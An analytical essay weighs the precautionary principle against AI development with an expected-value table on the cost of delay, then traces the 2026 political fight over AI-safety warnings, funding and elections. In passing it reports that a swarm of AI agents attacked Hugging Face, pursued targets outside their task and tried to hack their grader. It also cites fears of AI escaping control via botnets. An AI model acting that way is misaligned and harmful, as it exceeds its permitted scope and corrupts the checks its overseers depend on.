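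Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks too, so a rule against creating risks forbids both the activity and its regulation. For example, a government that bans genetically modified crops because they might harm health may deprive hungry people of cheap food, but allowing the crops means accepting whatever danger they carry, so either choice breaks the principle. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of the argument, states that the strong form forbids every course of action, including inaction. A ban on advanced AI might likewise lead to the deaths of patients whom AI would have cured, while allowing its development might lead to the death of everyone.

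Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect how unlikely an outcome is and forget the side effects of regulation. Some of this could well apply to fear of AI. Films have made a machine uprising easy to imagine, but nobody can picture the particular patient who will die because a drug arrived ten years late. Developers can make the same errors, because they can picture the cures but have no past example of human extinction to remember. Both sides therefore have reason to check their judgment, but Sunstein's account doesn't show which of them has misjudged the risks.

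He also noticed that people invoke precaution for profit. He wrote that European farmers used it to hold back American competitors who relied more on genetically modified crops. This is a precedent for the suspicion that AI companies use safety rules against their rivals.

In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read answers the charge that precaution leads to paralysis. He argues that someone who stays at home forever to avoid being run over isn't being cautious, because a life without exercise is also dangerous. He says people must think of precaution "in the round" and choose what is safer on balance.

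This reply saves the principle from absurdity, but anyone applying the principle must then compare the dangers on both sides, which is what Sunstein wanted regulators to do. Read does not accept that this reduces precaution to cost-benefit analysis. He thinks it is wrong to gamble with some harms even if the odds are known, and that a detailed forecast is unnecessary when the possible gain is fairly small and the possible loss is unlimited. He is writing about greenhouse gases, and his argument suits them better than AI, because even many AI-risk advocates expect enormous benefits from AI if it works as intended.

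### More's proactionary principle

Max More belongs to the transhumanist movement, which hopes to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. In "The Perils of Precaution", a series of blog posts, More (2010) listed machine intelligence among the technologies that the precautionary principle would block.

More's main complaint is about the burden of proof. An activist need only raise a question about possible harm, and the innovator, "guilty until proven innocent", then has to answer it. The activist imagines the worst case for the new technology but assumes that stopping it will do no harm. He also found the results inconsistent. Regulators strictly controlled crops altered by splicing in particular genes but hardly checked crops altered with radiation or toxic chemicals, a much more random method.

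He also argued that a halt prevents people from learning what they need to know to end it. Doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. After a patient died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, the US regulator's response set the whole field back by years. The regulator could have required better safeguards and let research continue.

This argument has some force for AI, because safety researchers need capable models to study. Goertzel's plan to build early systems and learn from them relies on the same idea. But a failed transfusion killed one patient and left doctors able to learn from it, which would be impossible if the first serious failure of a superhuman AI killed everyone. How far More's lesson applies to AI therefore depends on whether a hard takeoff is likely, which is disputed, and on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones.

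Max More also suspected the principle's supporters of self-interest. He thought it appealed to established businesses that doubted their own ability to innovate, and to regulators because its vagueness would let them pick their targets. He named regulatory capture as one likely result, 13 years before Andreessen made the same charge about AI.

More's alternative came out of a 2004 meeting organised by the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) treats the freedom to innovate as valuable, even critical, to humanity and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Under the principle, decision makers should count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should restrict an activity only if the harm is both significantly probable and severe, and set a date to reconsider any restriction.

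More and the Wingspread group agree on procedure more than their rhetoric suggests. Both want decision makers to hear from everyone affected and to consider every reasonable alternative, including "no action". They disagree about who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, as evidence about advanced AI usually is.

Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* opposes the precautionary principle but still leaves room for AI-risk advocacy. It ranks danger to human life above danger to other species, and irreversible harm above temporary harm. A proposed restriction would pass More's test if its advocates had good grounds for estimating a 20% chance of extinction, but not if they could show only that extinction is possible.

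### How unlikely is unlikely enough

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. His argument is a reason to put the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger. Criminal courts similarly require the prosecution to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be far worse than investigating one needlessly.

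Price was answering a *Nature* editorial that had told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and suggested that such talk helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. He called such dismissal "little short of reckless", since the editors could not have had the expertise to rule the danger out. He advised decision makers to disregard attacks on the motives of people who give a warning unless the attacks bear on the warning's credibility. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold could make its seals fail. A NASA official said he was appalled by their advice, the engineers' managers overruled them, and seven people died.

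Price's rule identifies which risks to take seriously, but not how to respond to them. A 1% chance of extinction is far above any sensible threshold for attention, but the response it justifies might be research, compulsory tests or a complete halt. Price does suggest a standard for acceptable risk, based on commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He regards this as a very crude upper limit for a technology that could end the species. Making that standard a condition for building AI would bring back the strong form of the principle, because nobody could measure so small a risk in a machine that doesn't exist yet.

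Sunstein has since considered catastrophic risks separately, with AI among his examples. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses cases in which people know what could happen but not how likely it is. He asks how anyone could choose between 10% and 60% as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. Regulators who cannot answer may turn to the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For potentially horrific risks, this leads to what he calls a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle.

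The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, had already set conditions for using maximin this way. The people choosing must lack reliable probabilities and care little about what they could gain beyond the safe minimum. The threat must be realistic, and the rejected options must include an outcome that people could hardly accept.

AI fails this last condition. Sunstein writes that eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He therefore wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what society would give up to prevent it. They can often answer both questions roughly without any probabilities. His test favours measures that give up few of AI's benefits, such as better security against theft of a model's weights. It doesn't clearly favour a long halt to AI, because although extinction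 is about as bad as an outcome can be, a halt might mean giving up a great deal.

He also thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the odds. They can usually give at least a range, such as 1% to 5%, and use it to estimate what a precaution would save.

### Whether advocates need the principle

The best-known advocates mostly argue from probability. The Scary Idea that Goertzel attacked was the claim that catastrophe is highly likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim in the title of their book. Kokotajlo's estimate of 80% and Christiano's of 50% are far too high to need a special rule for remote dangers. If one of these estimates is right, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports drastic action, so the criticisms of the precautionary principle hardly matter.

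Advocates' arguments come closer to the precautionary principle when somebody challenges their estimates. Salamon's fallback, as Goertzel remembered it, was "better safe than sorry", an argument that has to account for what we would give up to be safe. SIAI's demand for a proof of friendliness also closely resembled the strong form of the principle in practice, because it put the whole burden of proof on the builder. But the demand rested on a high estimate of the danger, so a critic has to dispute that estimate and can't rely on Sunstein's paralysis argument alone.

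The objection that precaution does harm of its own is strongest against more moderate advocates, who put the risk at 5% or 10%. At those levels, the number of people who would die during a delay matters a great deal.

### The lives lost to delay

Goertzel made this complaint in the 2010 essay that IEET republished. Half joking, he told the commenter who had brought up the Holocaust that anyone who avoided building beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was killing his grandmother. He was sure that advanced AI would help cure disease and greatly extend human life.

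Somebody could believe that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still reasonably oppose delaying it. Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-year delay would cut that risk to 3%. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 160 million lives in expectation. Suppose also that advanced AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half of all deaths in the world, as soon as it arrived. The delay would then result in 300 million deaths that AI would have prevented, nearly twice the number of lives saved.

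Changing one assumption at a time often reverses the answer:

| Change to the starting case | Expected lives saved by delay | Lives lost to delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 million | 300 million | Build now |
| Five years achieve the same reduction | 160 million | 150 million | Delay |
| The delay cuts the risk to 1% | 320 million | 300 million | Delay |
| The delay cuts the risk from 50% to 40% | 800 million | 300 million | Delay |
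| AI would prevent only 10 million deaths a year | 160 million | 100 million | Delay |
| 100 billion future people count fully | 2.16 billion | 300 million | Delay |
| 100 billion future people count 5% each | 260 million | 300 million | Build now |
| AI would also end other extinction risks of 0.2% a year | About 0 | 300 million | Build now |

If only people alive today count, each year of delay has to reduce the risk by at least 0.375 percentage points to be worthwhile. Eliminating a 5% risk would therefore justify a delay of at most about 13 years, while eliminating a 50% risk would justify up to about 133 years. Much of the quarrel between people who want a halt and people who find the idea monstrous may come from different estimates of the initial risk, even if both groups care equally about human life.

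Price's aviation standard looks far too strict on the same assumptions. Cutting the risk from two in 10 million to one in 10 million would save 800 expected lives. At 30 million preventable deaths a year, 800 people would die in 14 minutes.

However, the figure of 30 million is a high estimate, which favors Goertzel's side. Even a superhuman AI would need time to test treatments and get them to patients. A halt to the most advanced general systems could also leave narrower medical AI alone. If the narrower tools could prevent half of those deaths anyway, the ten-year delay would result in 150 million additional deaths and be slightly better than no delay.

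The interests of future generations usually outweigh these considerations. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, should maximise safety rather than speed. Very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses a huge amount of possible good. But that is a small part of the future, and extinction would lose all of it. If the future would last a billion years, for example, raising the chance of survival by two percentage points is worth 20 million years in expectation, while a ten-year delay loses ten.

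A much smaller future population is enough to change the answer. In the starting case, the two sides are equal if 7 billion future people count as much as people alive now. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people will be born in a little over 50 years. But someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing will give those future people no weight, and for that person the argument from Goertzel's grandmother remains strong.

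One argument for delaying AI is that a society can end a delay that has gone on too long but can't recover from extinction. Death is just as permanent, however, for a patient who dies during the delay. Irreversibility therefore adds to the case for delay mainly if humanity's future has value beyond the lives of people now alive.

Goertzel's other argument holds even if future people count fully. In IEET's version of the essay, he suspects that people cannot manage the dangers of nanotechnology, biotechnology and other new inventions without help, and that advanced AGI is humanity's best hope of surviving the century. If so, delay has its own risk of extinction. At 0.2% a year, that risk would cancel the whole two-point reduction after ten years of waiting, and at 0.3% it would leave humanity less safe than if it had not waited. Bostrom's conclusion that safety comes before speed can't settle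 this, because Goertzel argues that speed is safer. The disagreement is about how dangerous the other technologies are and whether AI would make them less so. Amodei fears that AI could instead help someone make a biological weapon.

The calculation also depends on everybody stopping and on researchers using the time well. If one careful team stops alone and less careful ones carry on, the risk may rise. If research stops too, as More feared, ten years might pass with 300 million deaths and no reduction in risk.

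### Precaution in AI policy

Direct appeals to the principle are only a small part of the AI debate. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, discussed it in a blog post soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry in early 2025. It credited the European Union with applying the principle through the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive, and said US companies had largely abandoned the voluntary assurances they gave the Biden administration in 2023.

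The European example is weaker than it sounds. The Commission withdrew the proposed liability directive in 2025. The AI Act bans a few uses, imposes duties on risky systems and leaves most AI alone. This approach is closer to the Commission's 2000 guidelines on precaution, which Sunstein found generally sensible because they call for proportionate measures and for comparing costs and benefits.

Ethics Unwrapped concluded that the principle probably doesn't help much with AI. Experts disagree so widely about the dangers and benefits that it is hard to say whether the evidence is strong enough to trigger the principle, or whether restricting AI would do more harm than allowing it. Ethics Unwrapped still recommends anticipating damage rather than repairing it afterward, and says that "better safe than sorry" isn't bad advice when experts are talking about an apocalypse. Under Sunstein's distinction,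 this is an argument for the weak form of the principle.

The clearest recent demand based on the strong form of the precautionary principle came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Like the Wingspread group, the signatories would have developers wait until doubts were resolved. Because the ban covers only superintelligence, it leaves most medical uses of AI untouched, so Goertzel's objection is weaker against it than against a general halt.

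Most 2026 proposals are milder. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for the means to slow AI development, which would keep a later delay possible without the losses of delaying now. Jay Obernolte, whom Ethics Unwrapped had cited as a defender of free enterprise against overregulation, is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which provides for outside evaluation of models.

The dispute over Anthropic's leaked bill was largely about the burden of proof, though its critics seldom described it that way. The draft put the burden on the government, much as More wanted, while Mowshowitz's rule of taking a model down first would shift it to the developer. His rule would do more harm than Anthropic's if officials raised many false alarms, but less if they missed one real catastrophe.

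A temporary ban may also become permanent, because opponents of a technology can always find some remaining doubt. By Bostrom's reasoning, if a ban had a 5% chance of never ending, and humanity without superintelligence could achieve only half of what it otherwise might, the ban would lose 2.5% of the future's expected value, more than the two percentage points it gained in the starting case. Legislators could reduce this danger by borrowing from *The Proactionary Principle* and setting a date on which the ban would lapse unless they voted to renew it.

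## How the dispute became a political campaign

For about 25 years, people argued over the motives of AI-risk advocates mainly on mailing lists, in essays and before legislative committees. In September 2026 the argument reached the president of the United States six days after one researcher resigned. As in many partisan disputes, an alarming event came first, then somebody explained who must be behind it, organised groups repeated the explanation, and officials adopted it. In this case the steps partly overlapped because David Sacks, who did the most to supply the explanation, was an investor and podcast host who was also a presidential adviser.

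### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He called for a pause in AI development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. His posts had 173 million views by 25 September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, from an interview with Coxon, that he had given up his Anthropic shares to leave. Coxon said in the interview that people under pressure to race have to cut corners.

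Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that same week that the alarm was a "psyop". On 16 September Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation itself, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Coxon gave up his shares when Anthropic was about to sell stock to the public, which counts against this theory. He may still have had help with the wording or the timing, as whistleblowers often do, but that wouldn't make the warning insincere.

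Amodei published his own warning on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

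1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law could stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

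Amodei argued for slowing AI development rather than halting it. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. He mentioned that such advocacy had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Parts of the essay could reinforce those accusations, such as his claim that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. A pact among the leading companies to slow down together would tend to keep them in the lead.

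Altman and Musk both backed the essay the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman promised to give evaluators the same access. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", according to the newsletter essay *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), which complains that the endorsement required nothing of Musk. Grech adds that neither man defended the idea in the first days after Trump attacked it. By the end of the month, however, ABC News was reporting that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had taken their warnings to the United Nations.

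Some of the suspicion came from people who wanted more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. His complaint would hold even if Amodei were sincere, and a law that took the decisions away from the companies would address it.

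During a visit to Ireland, Trump had rejected pacing, saying it would give China an advantage, and had blamed unnamed "negative forces". On 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said he was breaking the hoax that AI would destroy the world and robots would march into cities. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared these fears to warnings about climate change. According to Basu, he also grouped them with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. That day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

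The accusation lost detail as it spread. Sacks had accused particular companies of seeking particular advantages, which readers can compare with the text of a bill. His phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", which echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex", is vaguer because a speaker can use it to allege a conspiracy without saying who belongs to it. Trump's version added Democrats and China but dropped any explanation of how the conspirators would make money. It also implies an unlikely partnership between OpenAI and Anthropic, since OpenAI's president was helping to fund one network of super PACs while Anthropic helped to fund the network that opposed it.

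### Who spread the backlash

Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises, and writes for its publication, Model Republic. He wanted to know whether the reaction against Coxon and Amodei was honest scepticism about a well-funded movement or a campaign by the AI industry and its allies. With the help of AI tools, he searched X by keyword, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash.

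Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many AI-safety donors and researchers belong to it. Another was that AI safety is tied to the "woke left". A third was criticism of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. A fourth was that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long been around, but each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

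Some of the most active accounts had a clear interest in the outcome. Johnston lists Leading the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and the White House, along with two groups that oppose AI regulation, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found a few commentators whose links to the industry were uncertain.

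Others had no known ties to it. Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", posted heavily. So did a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismissed the fears as industry hype. Their posts are the best evidence in Johnston's own data that the backlash was more than an industry operation, since people who distrust AI companies can reject the companies' warnings without encouragement from Andreessen Horowitz.

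Johnston concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He shows that people with money at stake promoted the story heavily. It is harder to tell whether they coordinated, because a big news event can cause a spike in attacks by itself. Suppose 50 people who dislike AI-safety groups each have a 10% chance of attacking them on an ordinary day and a 60% chance on the day after a post that everyone has seen. The number of attackers would rise from about five to about 30, even if none of them had ever spoken to another.

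Johnston searched for the attacks and then looked at who had made them, so his collection can't be used to estimate what share of all criticism came from the industry. It would also miss critics who used other words. AI tools can misread sarcasm, or mistake quoting an attack for agreeing with it. Johnston also campaigns on one side of this dispute, and OpenAI had served his group with a subpoena the year before.

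Payments, shared drafts or instructions would be much better evidence of coordination than a chart of posts. Johnston has looked for such signs elsewhere. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspicious similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers who opposed a bill to keep advanced chips from China. The Midas Project has also compiled evidence that a paid influencer campaign amplified some of Innovation Council Action's videos, according to *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026). If that is right, at least part of the backlash was paid for, though that wouldn't show that the rest was.

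### The case against the evaluators

Four days before Johnston's analysis appeared, a group on the other side, the Foundation for Freedom Online, published its own investigation, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The foundation campaigns against what it regards as government-backed censorship of the internet, and its director, Mike Benz, worked at the State Department during Trump's first term. The investigation argues that people who once policed speech on social media are now trying to control AI, with the help of wealthy donors, friendly companies and sympathetic journalists.

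It describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations produce and interpret alarming findings, and charities subsidise journalists who report on them. In this account, the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators with more power, and the people who defined the danger become its official assessors.

Part of this description is accurate. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, and Amodei cited the investigation in his essay, where he also proposed giving METR a permanent place inside the laboratories. An organisation gains influence when a company or government responds to its findings by requiring more of its services. Accountants and building inspectors have the same conflict of interest, and the usual remedy is to regulate them too. Several risk advocates made much the same point when they objected that Anthropic's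 leaked bill would let evaluators certify themselves.

The report is less convincing when it moves from incentives to people. Its fullest example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested alternatives to simply banning or restoring Trump's Facebook account, such as delaying his posts by seven days or making readers watch instructional material and answer questions before they could see posts that broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee that advised on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. Someone who cares about free speech could reasonably object to his proposals, but one adviser to a small grant programme is weak evidence about a whole field, and he doesn't work for METR.

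Foundation for Freedom Online criticises METR itself by pointing out that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that it works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half of its money from the federal government. Neither fact bears on whether METR measures AI correctly. METR has also published results that don't support alarm about AI, including a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. An organisation that existed to frighten people would probably not have published that trial. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models.

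The description of AI safety as a partisan project leaves out many Republicans. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* (Woolf), the Texas state senator Angela Paxton recalls her dismay when she learned that Congress might block state AI laws for ten years, which would have undone a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. In July 2026 Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of the Public First network, announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). But Paxton's objection dates from the summer of 2025, before Public First existed.

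Johnston and the foundation both trace who funds, employs or repeats whom, and both treat dense connections as a sign of a plan. Such connections are normal in any small field where people change jobs often and read one another's work.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had already tried to find the hidden backers by legal means. In 2025 it was fighting a lawsuit from Musk, who accused it of abandoning its mission as a nonprofit, and it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it. They included Encode, Johnston's Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena at home while he was sitting down to dinner.

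Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company found it suspicious that several groups had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported his remarks along with Sacks's attack on Anthropic that week. Both men suggested that some advocates were acting in their own interest or for billionaires behind the scenes. The groups saw this as an attempt to intimidate them.

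OpenAI had some legitimate reason to ask whether Musk, who was suing it, was funding its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting his side of the case, and he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, the California safety law, which had little to do with Musk's claims. Calvin and Johnston both said that Musk did not fund their organisations. Joshua Achiam, who led work at OpenAI on the social effects of its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

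A subpoena does more damage than a hostile podcast, because a small charity has to pay lawyers to answer it even if it has nothing to hide. It can also settle questions that a podcast can't, because lying in response carries legal penalties. If OpenAI found evidence that Musk was directing its critics, it had a strong reason to publish it. Within a year OpenAI faced the same suspicion, as many of the accounts Johnston studied claimed that AI-safety groups were working to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

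### The money on each side

Both camps advise people to follow the money, and AI companies fund both sides. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few named executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes money for both light regulation and stronger safeguards. The centre, which campaigns for tighter rules on political spending, objects to all of it because it believes a handful of very rich donors drown out everybody else.

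Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its rival, Public First, started some months later to counter it, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Amodei gave Public First $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First Action on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. The condition matters less than it appears to, because a network that gets a large sum for other work can shift its remaining donations to elections.

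Observers also expected a third group, Innovation Council Action, to be a major force. It launched in March 2026 with a pledge to spend $100 million on the midterms, about as much as Leading the Future had started with. Hashim found that its PAC dissolved without raising or spending anything. He also found a Utah filing that lists two senior executives of Craft Ventures, Sacks's investment firm, among the group's three directors. Craft replied that it is not a donor and has no involvement, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The filing is a stronger link than anything in the foundation's report about METR, but it doesn't show that Sacks directs the group.

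Advocates have had large donors for much longer. The biggest is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Jaan Tallinn has funded many of the smaller groups. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens of another cryptocurrency, then worth about $665 million.

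| Group or donor | Documented sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $100 million at launch | 2026 elections |
| Innovation Council Action | $100 million pledged, no spending found | 2026 elections |
| Public First's super PACs | About $15 million on a single primary | 2026 elections |
| Anthropic | At least $20 million to Public First Action | Advocacy outside elections |
| Coefficient Giving | Hundreds of millions over about a decade | Research, training and policy work |
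| Vitalik Buterin | About $665 million to the Future of Life Institute | The institute's work over many years |

Which side looks richer depends on the period and the kinds of spending counted. Leading the Future had the largest declared fund in the 2026 campaign. Over ten years, philanthropists have put far more into AI-risk work than the industry's super PACs have spent on elections, though much of that money paid for technical research not aimed at voters. The table omits the companies' spending on lobbyists and their donations to Trump's inauguration, which Campaign Legal Center says brought them influence over his administration's policies.

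Sacks and the foundation are right that these donors have close ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Karnofsky, who criticised SIAI in 2012, later ran Open Philanthropy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Donors have also funded journalism about AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Moskovitz's foundation and the Future of Life Institute, publishes *Transformer*, which Hashim edits. That is a reason to check his article on Innovation Council against the Utah filing, which is public.

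These ties give some donors a financial interest in Anthropic's success, but not control over what advocates say. For example, leaders of Tallinn's Future of Life Institute signed the MisAnthropic Statement.

### The elections of 2026

The two networks had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who co-authored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him in the June Democratic primary for the 12th District, and that Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge gives a lower combined figure of $21.3 million, which is 42% of the networks' total spending on primaries. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a company that supplies software to the immigration authorities, and contained little about AI policy.

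Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had kept out the legislator who wrote a law it disliked, but it did not get an opponent of such laws in his place. Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future and lost. Leading the Future may have been aiming at other politicians as much as at Bores. A legislator who sees a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising might decide not to write the next AI bill, an effect that would not show up in election results.

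The networks became more cautious after the primary. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the companies had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, thought they had underestimated public anger over data centres and over systems that their makers say will automate jobs "and maybe kill us all".

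On 3 November, the Republican Darline Graham lost South Carolina's Senate race to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham, the most AI groups spent on any competitive general-election race. Stan also reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But in the closest races, most of the Republicans Public First's network backed also lost, as did most of those backed by Leading the Future's.

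AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. Some accounts give larger sums because they include cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, put the two industries' total at $250 million, of which $170.5 million came from crypto. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that by the morning after the election, the industries' side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result, with $74.7 million spent backing the losers and $28.3 million backing the winners. Most of the losing money came from crypto, and most of that went into one Senate race in Ohio, so these figures are a poor measure of how voters feel about AI.

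Super PACs' win rates can overstate their influence. Fairshake, the crypto network that the AI groups imitated, claimed a win rate of about 92%. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, so any win rate it advertises needs the same scrutiny.

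Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The results fit his view but can't prove it, because Democrats did well overall and nobody knows how much Graham would have lost by without the $4.8 million.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

The best evidence that the September events reached the public comes from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats. Johnston cites its finding that AI's salience, or how much the issue matters to people, rose more in one week than it had in the previous year. Salience can rise among people who believe a warning and among people who are angry because they think it's a hoax, so the poll doesn't show which side gained.

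Americans were uneasy about AI long before Coxon resigned. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share was nearly unchanged in 2025, at 50%, after two years of warnings about extinction and claims that the warnings were hype. But the question covers every kind of concern, so it could miss a shift from worry about jobs to worry about catastrophe.

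The opposition at the polls had more to do with data centres. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup survey in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Chow likewise credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win. Someone who votes against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills hasn't taken a position on whether Amodei is sincere.

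A pollster could measure the effect of the accusations by randomly assigning people to three groups. The first would read only Coxon's warning, the second would read it with Sacks's claim that somebody had orchestrated it, and the third would read it with Johnston's claim that the industry was behind the backlash. If Sacks's claim lowered belief in the danger only among Republicans, it would be working mainly as a party signal. It would be more worrying if both claims made people trust everyone less, because a public that believes nobody about AI would also ignore a true warning.
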